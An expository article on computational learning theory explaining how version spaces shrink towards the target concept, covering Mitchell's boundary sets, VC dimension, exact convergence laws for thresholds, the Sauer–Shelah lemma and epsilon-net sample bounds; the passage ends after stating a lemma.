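# How version spaces converge to the target concept as realizable samples grow

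## What is a version space, and what would it mean for it to converge?

In machine learning, a version space is the set of all hypotheses, from a class the designer chose in advance, that agree with every labelled example seen so far. New examples can remove hypotheses from the set but never restore them. Version spaces are part of computational learning theory, the study of how many examples a learner needs before its predictions become reliable. If examples arrive at random and every label is correct, the version space would ideally converge to the rule that produces the labels. Whether it does depends on the class and on how convergence is defined.

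The setting has only a few parts. An instance space X holds the things to classify, such as numbers, patients or days. A concept is a rule that gives each instance the label 0 or 1, or equivalently the set of instances that it labels 1. The hypothesis class H is the collection of concepts that the learner will consider. One concept, the target c, produces the true labels. Instances x_1, x_2, … arrive independently from a single probability distribution P over X (the usual abbreviation is i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), each with its label c(x_i). The learner knows neither P nor c. If c belongs to H, the sample is realizable, because at least one hypothesis in the class fits all the labels however many arrive. After n examples the version space is

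V_n = {h ∈ H : h(x_i) = c(x_i) for i = 1, …, n}.

Defining convergence also requires a distance from the target. The standard choice, which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues adopted in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), is the probability that a hypothesis misclassifies a fresh instance from the same distribution as the sample. The error region of a hypothesis h is the set h Δ c of points on which h and the target c differ, and the error is err(h) = P(h Δ c).

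Thresholds on a line are a simple example. The threshold h_a labels a number x with 1 if x ≥ a and with 0 otherwise. Suppose the target is the threshold at 0.6, and the first four instances are 0.15, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. Then h_a is in the version space exactly when 0.4 < a ≤ 0.7. A fifth instance at 0.8 would change nothing, since every threshold in that range already labels it 1. A fifth instance at 0.5, with label 0, would narrow the range to 0.5 < a ≤ 0.7. If P is uniform on [0, 1], the error of h_a is |a − 0.6|, so the instance at 0.5 would reduce the worst error in the version space, written r_n, from 0.2 to 0.1. Strictly, r_n is the supremum of err(h) over V_n, because V_n may not contain a threshold whose error equals r_n. Before the fifth instance, for example, thresholds just above 0.4 have errors arbitrarily close to 0.2, but none has an error of exactly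 0.2.

### Mitchell's version spaces

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. His *Version Spaces* (1977) described a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, without backtracking, and discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. *Generalization as Search* (1982) developed the approach. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses the same one, with labels +1 and −1.

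Listing every surviving hypothesis is impractical for all but tiny classes, so Mitchell's method orders hypotheses from specific to general and stores only two boundary sets, the most specific survivors (S) and the most general (G). One hypothesis is at least as general as another if it labels 1 everything that the other labels 1. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook, proves that when both sets are well defined, the version space consists of exactly the hypotheses that lie between some member of S and some member of G.

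The proviso matters even for thresholds. In the example above, the most specific consistent threshold is 0.7, but there is no most general one, because 0.4 is excluded and every consistent threshold has a slightly lower, more general one that is also consistent.

The chapter's running example is a friend, Aldo, who enjoys a water sport on some days and not on others. Six attributes describe a day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. A hypothesis is a conjunction of requirements on them, such as "sunny sky and strong wind". That gives 973 distinct hypotheses over 96 possible days. Four examples go a long way:

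- Aldo enjoys a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, strong wind, warm water and an unchanging forecast. S now holds the single hypothesis that demands exactly that day, while G still holds the one that accepts every day.
- Aldo also enjoys a day that differs only in having high humidity, so S drops its requirement on humidity.
- Aldo does not enjoy a rainy, cold, humid day with a changing forecast. G must now exclude it, and splits into three hypotheses: "sunny", "warm" and "forecast unchanging".
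- Aldo enjoys a sunny, warm day with cool water and a changing forecast. S drops its requirements on water and forecast, and G loses "forecast unchanging".

Six hypotheses remain. S holds "sunny, warm and strong wind", G holds "sunny" and "warm", and three others lie in between.

Mitchell defines convergence as the point where S and G contain the same single hypothesis. The learner moves towards the correct hypothesis if the examples contain no errors and H contains the target. A single wrong label permanently removes the target from the version space. With enough further data, the version space then becomes empty, so the learner can detect that something went wrong.

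This notion of convergence suits a finite class, but it cannot be met even for thresholds on the real line. The thresholds consistent with any finite sample fill an interval, so infinitely many remain however narrow the interval becomes. A useful notion must allow many consistent concepts, as long as they are nearly correct.

### Consistent learners and the VC dimension

Most learning algorithms output one hypothesis instead of keeping the whole version space. A consistent learner always outputs some member of V_n. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning "medium build" for men, a rectangle in the plane of weight and height (150 to 185 pounds, 5'4" to 6'0"). Their learner outputs the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it never includes a negative example.

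Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing a hypothesis in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. On a realizable sample that minimum is zero, so ERM is the same as consistent learning. Hanneke and Xu (2024) explain in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that no ERM rule can have error above r_n, the worst surviving error, and that some ERM rule comes arbitrarily close to it. So r_n is the tightest error guarantee for a consistent learner when nothing else is known about it.

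How fast V_n can converge to the target concept depends on how rich H is. The number of hypotheses is a poor measure of richness when H is infinite, so the standard measure counts labellings instead. H shatters a set of k instances if its hypotheses can produce all 2^k labellings of that set. The VC dimension of H (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. To prove that the VC dimension is at least d, it is enough to find one shattered set of size d, but proving that it is at most d requires showing that H shatters no larger set.

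Sutherland (2025) proves in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that the class H of thresholds has VC dimension 1. The thresholds at −1 and 1 give the point 0 different labels, so H shatters a set of size one. For any two points p < q, no threshold labels p with 1 and q with 0, because threshold functions never decrease, so H shatters no set of size two.

Intervals, which label 1 the points between two ends, have VC dimension 2. For any two points, there is an interval that contains both, one that contains neither, and one for each point alone. With three points, an interval that contains the outer two must also contain the middle one. Blumer and colleagues extend the argument to show that unions of at most s intervals have dimension 2s and axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have dimension 4. If the number of intervals is unlimited, the dimension is infinite. A finite class H has dimension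 at most log₂ |H|, since shattering d points takes 2^d hypotheses, so Aldo's 973 hypotheses have dimension at most 9. The class of thresholds is infinite but has dimension 1.

### Four readings of convergence

"The version space converges to the target" can mean at least four things.

1. Identification: the target is the only hypothesis that survives for ever, so the intersection of all the V_n is {c}. This is Mitchell's notion carried to the limit.
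2. Vanishing worst error: r_n tends to 0. Every survivor, including the worst, ends up close to the target.
3. Vanishing disagreement: the region of disagreement, DIS(V_n), is the set of points on which at least two survivors give different labels, and its probability tends to 0. In Aldo's case, all six survivors accept a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast, so that day lies outside the region although it was never among the examples. A sunny, warm day with light wind splits them three against three.
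4. Concentration of volume: fix a prior, meaning a probability distribution over H chosen before any data arrive. The volume of the version space is the share of the prior that still lies in V_n. For every ε > 0, the fraction of that volume belonging to hypotheses with error at most ε tends to 1. The volume itself may well shrink to nothing, as it does for thresholds under a uniform prior, so what counts is where the remainder lies.

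Identification differs from the other kinds of convergence in that it can fail when they hold and hold when they fail. Suppose that P puts all its weight on [0, 1] and the target is the threshold at 2. The threshold at 3 stays in the version space forever, because no instance between 2 and 3 ever arrives, but its error is 0, so the failure to identify the target doesn't matter for prediction.

The opposite failure, in which the intersection of all the V_n is the target alone but r_n does not shrink, is more serious. Hanneke and Xu describe a class on [0, 1] that consists of all finite sets together with the concept that labels every point 1. Let the all-ones concept be the target and let P be uniform. After n examples, the finite set {x_1, …, x_n} is still in the version space because it labels all the sampled points correctly. It labels almost every other point incorrectly, so its error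 is 1, and r_n equals 1 for every n. But no finite set contains infinitely many different points, so each wrong hypothesis eventually drops out, leaving only the target in the intersection.

If the probability of the region of disagreement goes to 0, so does the worst error. As long as c is in V_n, any point that a hypothesis h in V_n misclassifies is one where h and c differ, so it lies in the region of disagreement, and r_n ≤ P(DIS(V_n)). The converse fails when, for example, the hypotheses are all the single-point subsets of [0, 1] and the empty set, the target is the empty set, and P is uniform. Every hypothesis then has error 0 from the start, but for each unsampled point x, {x} stays in V_n and differs from the empty set at x, so the region of disagreement keeps probability 1.

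Concentration of volume is weaker than vanishing worst error. Once r_n falls below ε, every surviving hypothesis lies within ε of the target, and so does all the surviving volume, if there is any. The converse fails for the finite sets and the all-ones target, with a prior that gives the target half the weight and spreads the rest over the finite sets. As the sample eliminates finite sets, the fraction of surviving volume on the target tends to 1, but the worst surviving hypothesis still has error 1. A learner that sampled its hypothesis from the surviving prior would do very well, while a consistent learner that memorised the positive examples would fail completely.

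### When the class only approximates the target

So far we have assumed that c is in H. Hanneke and Xu use a looser definition, under which a distribution is realizable if H contains hypotheses with error arbitrarily close to 0, so the target itself may lie outside H.

Their example is the class of thresholds on the natural numbers, with a distribution that gives each number half the weight of the one before and labels every number 0. No threshold labels everything 0, but a large enough threshold is wrong only on a tail of tiny probability. The version space V_n after n examples contains the thresholds beyond the largest number seen. Any given threshold is eventually ruled out by an example at or above it, so the intersection of all the V_n is empty and identification fails. The largest error among the remaining thresholds still tends to 0, because they are wrong only on numbers larger than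 any seen so far.

This differs from Mitchell's warning about targets that the class cannot describe, where the version space eventually empties. A hypothesis with error δ disagrees with the target on at least one point in a sample of size n with probability at most nδ. Since H contains hypotheses with arbitrarily small δ, the version space is non-empty at every finite n with probability 1.

### Convergence in probability and almost surely

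Because r_n depends on a random sample, "r_n tends to 0" can also have two senses. Convergence in probability means that for every ε > 0, the probability that r_n exceeds ε tends to 0 as n grows. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability 1, an infinite run of samples produces a sequence r_1, r_2, … that tends to 0.

Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, but the converse is false in general. For example, suppose a light flashes at step n with probability 1/n, independently of all other steps. The chance of a flash at step n tends to 0, so the light goes dark in probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the light flashes infinitely often and never goes dark permanently.

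The worst surviving error cannot behave like the light. A hypothesis that agrees with the first n + 1 examples agrees with the first n, so V_{n+1} ⊆ V_n. A supremum over a smaller set is no larger, so r_{n+1} ≤ r_n. On every run, then, r_n is a non-increasing sequence that never goes below 0, and it has a limit; call it R. Suppose now that r_n tends to 0 in probability, and fix ε > 0. If R exceeds ε, then r_n exceeds ε for every n, which gives

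Pr(R > ε) ≤ Pr(r_n > ε) for every n.

The right-hand side tends to 0 and the left-hand side does not depend on n, so Pr(R > ε) = 0 for every ε > 0. The event R > 0 is the union of the countably many events R > 1, R > 1/2, R > 1/3, and so on, each of which has probability 0. It therefore has probability 0 too, and r_n tends to 0 almost surely. So for the worst surviving error, convergence in probability and almost sure convergence to 0 are equivalent, and a bound on Pr(r_n > ε) that tends to 0 for every ε > 0 establishes both.

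The proof uses nothing about H except that the version spaces are nested, so it also covers the looser definition of realizability. It carries over to the region of disagreement too, which can only shrink as examples accumulate (Hanneke 2015, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*). The proof assumes that the event "r_n exceeds ε" has a well-defined probability. Hanneke makes the usual assumption that all such quantities are measurable, but it fails for sufficiently strange classes.

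The proof does not carry over to quantities that can increase, such as the error of a single consistent learner. In the threshold example, the learner might output 0.61 after four examples and then switch to 0.7 after the instance at 0.5, which multiplies its error by ten even though the version space shrinks. If r_n tends to 0, the learner's error must too, but otherwise the learner may converge in probability without converging almost surely. The fraction of the version space's volume near the target can also fall. Suppose the prior is uniform, the target is 0.6, and the surviving thresholds run from 0.55 to 0.70, so two thirds of the volume lies within 0.05 of the target. An instance at 0.59 with label 0 removes only thresholds within that distance, and the fraction drops to 6/11.

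## What does the shrinking look like in the simplest case?

For thresholds on the interval [0, 1], the whole course of convergence can be computed by hand. Let the target be the threshold at θ, strictly between 0 and 1, and let P be uniform. After n examples, let L_n be the distance from θ to the nearest example below it, and R_n the distance to the nearest example at or above it. If one side has no example yet, the distance runs to that end of the interval. As in the earlier example with the target at 0.6, the version space is the gap between the two neighbours of θ, θ − L_n < a ≤ θ + R_n, and the worst surviving error is the longer of the two distances:

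r_n = max(L_n, R_n).

### The exact law

For r_n to exceed ε, all n examples must miss the stretch of length ε just below θ, or all must miss the one just above it. Each of these events has probability (1 − ε)^n. Adding the two counts twice the runs in which both stretches stay empty, and those have probability (1 − 2ε)^n. So, as long as both stretches fit inside [0, 1],

Pr(r_n > ε) = 2(1 − ε)^n − (1 − 2ε)^n.

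With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, 0.95^100 is about 0.0059 and 0.9^100 is about 0.00003, so the probability that r_n exceeds ε is about 2(0.0059) − 0.00003 ≈ 0.012, or one run in 85. 72 examples are enough to bring r_n down to 0.05 with probability 95%. Cutting the failure probability tenfold, to 0.5%, takes only 45 more examples, while halving ε at the original confidence takes 74 more.

The average length of the gap follows from the same reasoning. L_n exceeds t with probability (1 − t)^n for every t below θ, and never exceeds θ. Integrating over t gives L_n a mean of (1 − (1 − θ)^(n+1))/(n + 1), and R_n has the same mean with θ and 1 − θ swapped. The expected gap is therefore

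(2 − θ^(n+1) − (1 − θ)^(n+1))/(n + 1),

which is very nearly 2/n once n is large. For θ = 0.6 and 100 examples it is 0.0198.

The n examples cut the interval into n + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The 2 appears because a fixed point is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one, which makes the piece around θ on average twice as long as a typical piece. It is still much shorter than the longest piece, whose length is about ln n / n. *Laws of the Iterated Logarithm for Order Statistics of Uniform Spacings* (Devroye, 1981) proves this with finer corrections. With a million examples, the average piece has length 0.000001, the piece around θ about 0.000002, and the longest about 0.000014. Because θ does not depend on the sample, r_n avoids the factor ln n. An adversary who chose θ after seeing the sample could put it at one end of the longest piece and make r_n nearly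 as long as that piece.

### The limit distribution

Since everything here is of order 1/n, the natural quantity to follow is n·r_n. Setting ε = t/n in the exact law and letting n grow gives

Pr(n·r_n > t) → 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t) = 1 − (1 − e^(−t))².

An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so the right-hand side is the probability that the larger of two independent such variables exceeds t. These variables are the limits of n·L_n and n·R_n. For finite n, L_n and R_n are slightly dependent, because an example that lands on one side of θ cannot land on the other. The dependence disappears in the limit because the probability that n·L_n > s and n·R_n > t is (1 − (s + t)/n)^n, which tends to e^(−s)·e^(−t).

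The limit has mean 3/2. The smaller of the two exponential variables has mean 1/2, and because exponential variables are memoryless, the larger one exceeds it by 1 on average. With 100 examples, the worst threshold in the version space has an average error of about 0.015. For large n, the median of r_n is about 1.23/n, and r_n is below 3.68/n with probability 95%.

These figures have no factor of ln n, although the general guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension includes one. For any learning algorithm, there is a threshold problem on the real line on which its expected error falls no faster than 1/n, so the 1/n rate doesn't come from looking only at the worst surviving hypothesis. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) credits this lower bound to *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves* (Schuurmans, 1997).

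### Other distributions

The exact law and its limit hold for any continuous distribution of examples, not just the uniform one. Let F(x) be the probability of an instance at or below x. Then the values F(x_i) are uniform on [0, 1], and the threshold at a has error |F(a) − F(θ)|. Replacing every number by its value under F therefore turns the problem into the uniform one with target F(θ).

The worst error follows the same distribution wherever the target lies, but the width of the surviving interval varies. If the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval around a target at 2 is, for large n, about seven times as wide as the interval around a target at 0, because the data are about seven times sparser near 2.

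The exception among continuous distributions is a target with all the data on one side, such as a threshold at 2 for data in [0, 1]. The target then has only one neighbouring sample point, so r_n exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)^n and has mean 1/(n + 1).

A distribution on finitely many points behaves differently, because r_n can reach 0. For example, each point could be a roll of a fair die, labelled 1 if it is at least 4. Once both a 3 and a 4 have come up, every surviving threshold labels all six faces correctly. So r_n is positive with probability 2(5/6)^n − (4/6)^n, which is 0.008 after 30 rolls and about two in a hundred million after 100. Bousquet and colleagues give a general argument for finite classes that also covers this case. If ε is the smallest positive error in the class, each wrong hypothesis survives n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so some wrong hypothesis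 survives with probability at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. Even an infinite class produces only finitely many labellings of finitely many points, so the number of labellings can replace |H|.

Exponential decay may take a long time to appear. If the distribution is uniform on 1,000 points, the probability that r_n is still positive is 0.99 after 100 examples and 0.00009 after 10,000. Through the first 100 examples, the data are hard to distinguish from continuous data.

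### A single run

The limit distribution describes many runs at one sample size. In a single run, r_n stays constant until an example lands in the gap, which shrinks the version space. The probability that the k-th example does so is the expected gap width at that point, about 2/k. Summing over k, the version space changes about 2 ln n times on average in n examples. For θ = 0.6, only about 27 of the first million examples change it, on average.

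n·r_n grows linearly while r_n stays constant, and falls only when an example lands on the longer side of the gap. With probability 1, it does not converge. For any level t, the probability that n·r_n exceeds t has a positive limit, so there is a positive probability that it exceeds t infinitely often. Whether it does so does not depend on any finite set of early examples, because closer ones eventually replace them as neighbours of θ. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the probability must then be 0 or 1, so it is 1. The same argument shows that n·r_n drops below any positive level infinitely often.

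This does not conflict with the equivalence of the two kinds of convergence for r_n, which relied on r_n never increasing. But it does mean that a confidence bound for a single n does not hold for a whole run. At any single large n, r_n is below 3.68/n with probability 95%, yet with probability 1 a run exceeds that bound infinitely often. Between the thousandth and the millionth example, a run makes on average a little over one separate excursion above it.

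How large must a bound be to hold from some point on? The first Borel–Cantelli lemma gives a quick answer: if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. The exact law gives Pr(r_n > ε) ≤ 2(1 − ε)^n ≤ 2e^(−nε), so

Pr(r_n > 2 ln n / n) ≤ 2/n².

These terms have a finite sum, so with probability 1, r_n ≤ 2 ln n / n for all sufficiently large n. The probability that the bound fails at any point after the thousandth example is at most 0.002. Any constant above 1 would work in place of the 2, but a smaller constant gives a weaker guarantee about when the bound starts to hold.

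The order ln n / n is too pessimistic because the sum counts each excursion many times. If the longer side has length c/n, the next example takes about n/c steps to land on it, and each of those steps adds to the sum. Simonelli and Wang (2022) avoid this in *An elementary proof of the law of iterated logarithm for minima* by counting only the last step of each excursion. They work with W_n, the smallest of n independent uniform numbers, and a boundary v_n that is eventually nonincreasing. The event that W_n is at least v_n and W_{n+1} is below v_n has probability v_n(1 − v_n)^n. If these probabilities have a finite sum, W_n reaches the boundary only finitely often. If the sum is infinite and v_n is at least of order ln ln n / n, W_n reaches the boundary infinitely often. The second case is harder to prove because the events are dependent, so the proof has to show that events at very different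 sample sizes are nearly independent.

Setting v_n = a·ln ln n / n makes the terms roughly

a·ln ln n / (n (ln n)^a),

and their sum is finite exactly when a > 1. Hence n·W_n / ln ln n has upper limit 1 with probability 1.

This theorem about minima applies directly to the version space. Join the ends of [0, 1] to make a circle, and measure the distance from θ to each example, always going downwards. These distances are independent and uniform, and once some example has landed below θ, the smallest of them is L_n. Going upwards gives R_n in the same way. The upper limit of the larger of two sequences is the larger of their upper limits, so with probability 1

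lim sup n·r_n / ln ln n = 1.

Simonelli and Wang credit the criterion to Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund, who published it in the early 1970s, and note a similar earlier result by Ole Barndorff-Nielsen. Klass (1985), in *The Robbins-Siegmund Series Criterion for Partial Maxima*, extended it to the running maximum of independent draws from any distribution. Deheuvels (1986), in *Strong Laws for the k-th Order Statistic*, credits Jack Kiefer with settling the opposite question of how small the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers can get. For the minimum, Kiefer's test shows that n·L_n falls below 1/ln n infinitely often, but below 1/(ln n)^1.1 only finitely often.

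The double logarithm arises because changes to the version space are spread evenly over ln n, not over n. The number of nearly independent attempts at an excursion in a run of n examples is therefore proportional to ln n. The largest of m independent exponential variables is about ln m, so here it is about ln ln n. Mori and Oodaira (1976), in *A Functional Law of the Iterated Logarithm for Sample Sequences*, make this even spread over ln n precise for sample maxima, using a random pattern of points that keeps the same distribution when time is rescaled and the values are shifted to match. In terms of distances from θ, multiplying every sample size by ten and dividing every distance by ten gives a pattern with the same statistics. An excursion above a given level of n·r_n is thus as likely between one million and ten million examples as between one thousand and ten thousand.

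At realistic sample sizes, ln ln n is not an extreme level for n·r_n. At a million examples it is 2.63, which n·r_n exceeds with probability 14%. Deheuvels's finer boundary for the minimum starts with ln ln n + 2 ln ln ln n, which is 4.56 at a million examples, and n·r_n exceeds this with probability about 2%.

The shape of the largest excursions follows from a theorem in Wichura (1974), *On the Functional Form of the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*. If W is multiplied by n/ln ln n and followed over sample sizes nt for t > 0, then on almost every run the curves that these paths approach infinitely often are exactly the non-negative, non-increasing functions of t whose integral is at most 1. Such a curve can reach height 1 at t = 1 only by staying at 1 until then and dropping to 0 immediately afterwards. So at the highest peaks, the nearest example on one side of θ arrived when the sample was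 a tiny fraction of its present size, and a much closer one is about to arrive. The other side of the gap is short by comparison. The limiting probability that n(L_n + R_n) exceeds c is (1 + c)e^(−c), and the extra factor 1 + c is too small to change the upper limit, so the whole gap, divided by ln ln n / n, also has upper limit 1.

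## Why does finite VC dimension force every surviving hypothesis towards the target?

The calculation for thresholds worked because only the target's two nearest neighbours in the sample matter. Rectangles and half-planes have no such neighbours, so a general proof cannot depend on the shape of the error regions. Blumer and colleagues use only the VC dimension d to prove that if d is finite, r_n tends to 0 for every distribution and every target. Their proof also gives explicit sample sizes.

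### Finite classes

As in the example of the die, a hypothesis with error above ε survives n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Adding these probabilities over all such hypotheses, of which there are at most |H|, limits the chance that any of them survives (a step known as the union bound):

Pr(r_n > ε) ≤ |H| e^(−εn).

Haussler (1988) stated this result in terms of version spaces in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*. A version space is ε-exhausted when every hypothesis in it has error below ε. The probability that n examples fail to ε-exhaust the version space is at most |H|e^(−εn). Blumer and colleagues prove the same bound and credit it to Vapnik and their own earlier work.

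Solving for n shows that (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough to bring r_n down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For Aldo's 973 hypotheses, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 99 examples. This is slightly more than the 96 possible days, but random examples can repeat, so 99 of them may not cover every day.

The union bound is loose when hypotheses resemble each other. Thresholds on a grid of 1,000 points give 1,001 different labellings, and at ε = δ = 0.05 the formula requires 199 examples. On a grid of a million points it requires 337, and on the whole real line it gives no finite number because the class is infinite. Yet 72 examples suffice in all three cases. Two neighbouring thresholds survive or fail on almost exactly the same samples, but the union bound adds their survival probabilities as if they never survived together.

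### A second sample

Counting labellings of the sample instead of hypotheses gives a finite count, since n points have at most 2^n labellings, but it does not by itself bound the survivors' error. Every surviving hypothesis labels the sample exactly as the target does, so even one with error 0.5 can be distinguished from the target only on fresh points.

The proof therefore uses a hypothetical second sample y_1, …, y_n, drawn independently from the same distribution, which the learner never sees. Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017), in *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets*, trace the idea to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and note that learning theorists call it a ghost sample.

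Let Q be the event that some error region of probability above ε contains none of x_1, …, x_n. This is the same event as r_n > ε. Let J be the event that some such region contains none of the x's but at least εn/2 of the y's. If n ≥ 2/ε, then

Pr(Q) ≤ 2 Pr(J).

If Q occurs, we can pick one of the missed regions before looking at the second sample. Each y_i lands in that region with probability above ε, independently of the others, so on average more than εn of them do. The probability that at least εn/2 of them land there is above 1/2. For n ≥ 8/ε this follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, and Blumer and colleagues check the smaller sample sizes case by case. So when Q occurs, J also occurs with probability above 1/2.

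Whether a region has no x's and many y's depends only on which of the 2n points it contains. The distribution P still limits which regions count towards J, but dropping that limit can only make the event more likely.

### Random swaps

For each i, we flip a fair coin and exchange x_i with y_i if it lands heads. The 2n points are independent and identically distributed, so the exchanges don't change the probability of J. We can therefore hold the 2n points fixed and compute the probability over the coins alone.

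Fix a region that contains k of the 2n points. It can produce J only if k is at least εn/2 and all k points end up in the second sample. If the region contains both members of some pair, this is impossible. Otherwise the k points belong to k different pairs, and all k coins have to fall the right way, which has probability

2^(−k) ≤ 2^(−εn/2).

Blumer and colleagues shuffle all 2n points instead of swapping within pairs, and reach the same bound.

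If two error regions contain the same subset of the 2n points, they produce J under the same coin flips. The union bound therefore needs only one term for each pattern, meaning each subset of the 2n points that some error region picks out.

The error regions h Δ c form as many patterns on the 2n points as H has labellings of them. A point lies in h Δ c exactly when h and c label it differently, so flipping h's labels at every point that c labels 1 gives the pattern of h Δ c, and flipping them again recovers h's labels. This one-to-one correspondence holds for any c, whether or not c is in H, so the error regions have the same VC dimension as H.

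Write Π_H(m) for the growth function, the largest number of labellings that H gives to any m points. Putting the steps together,

Pr(r_n > ε) ≤ 2 Π_H(2n) 2^(−εn/2).

For n below 2/ε the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality also holds. The bound is informative only if the number of labellings grows more slowly than 2^(εn/2). It is useless for a class of infinite VC dimension, which can label some set of 2n points in all 2^(2n) ways.

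### How many labellings a VC class can produce

For a class of VC dimension d the growth function is 2^m up to m = d, by definition. Beyond that point it could conceivably fall just short of 2^m for ever. The Sauer–Shelah lemma excludes this:

Π_H(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For fixed d the right-hand side is a polynomial in m of degree d. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah all published versions of the lemma in 1971 and 1972.

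The proof removes one point at a time. Let F be the set of labellings that H gives to a set of m points. When we delete one point x from every labelling, those that differed only at x become identical. The number of labellings in F is therefore the number of distinct shortened labellings plus the number of those that came from two originals.

The shortened labellings cover m − 1 points and have VC dimension at most d. Those that come from two original labellings have VC dimension at most d − 1, because if they shatter a set A, every labelling of A occurs with both labels at x, so F shatters A ∪ {x}. By the lemma for m − 1 points, which we assume by induction, the first collection has at most C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, d) members and the second has at most C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1). These add up to the claimed bound by Pascal's rule, C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1) = C(m, i).

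For thresholds on m points, the lemma's bound of m + 1 labellings is exact. For axis-parallel rectangles in the plane (d = 4), it allows at most 6,196 of the more than a million possible labellings of 20 points.

A more compact form, valid for m ≥ d ≥ 1, is Π_H(m) ≤ (em/d)^d. Inserting it gives

Pr(r_n > ε) ≤ 2 (2en/d)^d 2^(−εn/2).

The exponential factor shrinks faster than the polynomial factor grows, so the right-hand side tends to 0 as n increases, for every ε. Because r_n never increases, it therefore converges to 0 almost surely.

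### The guarantee with constants

Solving the last inequality for n, Blumer and colleagues find that

n ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples suffice for r_n ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The result assumes a measurability condition that practically every class in machine learning meets. The number of examples does not depend on P or c.

The guarantee covers all surviving hypotheses at once. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, pointed out that a user who finds a consistent hypothesis in the class by any method can therefore trust it as much as one returned by a designed algorithm. For half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, 3,851 examples are enough for the guarantee at ε = δ = 0.05, whether the separating line comes from linear programming, the perceptron algorithm or a lucky guess.

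In geometry, this result is called the ε-net theorem. An ε-net for a family of regions is a set of points that contains a point from every region with probability above ε. A sample that is an ε-net for the error regions contains a counterexample to every hypothesis with error above ε, so r_n ≤ ε. David Haussler and Emo Welzl introduced the term in *ε-nets and simplex range queries* (1987), which uses random samples of points to help organise a database for geometric searches. *Approximating a convex body by a polytope using the epsilon-net theorem* (2017) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with the first proof. Haussler and Welzl's sample size has 8d in the second logarithm where Blumer and colleagues have 13, so the later bound is better for d ≥ 2 and slightly worse for d = 1.

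If we can choose the points instead of drawing them at random, we need far fewer. For thresholds under the uniform distribution, 19 evenly spaced points meet every interval longer than 0.05, so they rule out every threshold with error above 0.05, whatever the target. If we already knew the target, two points would be enough, one at distance 0.05 on each side.

With random points, thresholds show how much the general proof gives away. At ε = δ = 0.05 and d = 1, the first term in the maximum is 426 and the second 1,284, so the theorem asks for 1,284 examples, nearly 18 times the 72 that suffice. The loss comes from several places:

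- Solving for n in closed form costs about a factor of two. Putting the exact count of 2n + 1 labellings into 2 Π_H(2n) 2^(−εn/2) already brings the requirement down to 625.
- The second sample weakens the exponent. The true chance of missing a region of probability ε is about e^(−εn), but the proof has only 2^(−εn/2), or about e^(−0.35εn). With the true exponent and everything else unchanged, 193 examples would do.
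- The rest is the union bound over 2n + 1 patterns. For thresholds only two stretches matter, one on each side of the target.

The 72, by contrast, is close to a lower bound. Blumer and colleagues show that for any nontrivial concept class, every learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, here 57, on some distribution. To prove this, they use a distribution with probability ε on one point and the rest on another. The learner cannot know the rare point's label until that point appears in the sample.

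Later work greatly reduced the constant. Mustafa and Varadarajan report that, for fixed d and small ε, a random sample of about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) points is an ε-net with constant probability, a result they credit to Haussler and Welzl and to Komlós, Pach and Woeginger. The constant here is 1, compared with about 11.5 in the 1989 bound when it is written in natural logarithms. The logarithmic factor remains and is necessary for some classes.

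Even for finite classes, counting labellings can give a smaller sample bound than counting hypotheses. Blumer and colleagues consider the concepts on k yes-or-no variables that a hyperplane can separate. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) and at most 2^(k²) of them, so the finite-class bound grows like k², but their VC dimension is at most k + 1. For 1,000 variables and ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound requires at least 6.9 million examples and the VC bound 1.3 million. For ten variables, the finite-class bound is smaller, at most 1,450 examples against about 14,000, because the VC bound has large constants.

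Both bounds grow like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. This rate depends on realizability, because the proof only requires the sample to hit every large error region at least once, without estimating the region's size. If no hypothesis fits perfectly, the learner has to compare error frequencies, and the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε². *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives the corresponding sample size for finite classes as (1/(2ε²))(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)). With Aldo's 973 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 494 examples, compared with 99 in the realizable case.

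### From one sample size to a whole run

Solving the bound for ε instead of n gives a statement that Hanneke uses as a basic lemma. With probability at least 1 − δ,

r_n ≤ (2/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

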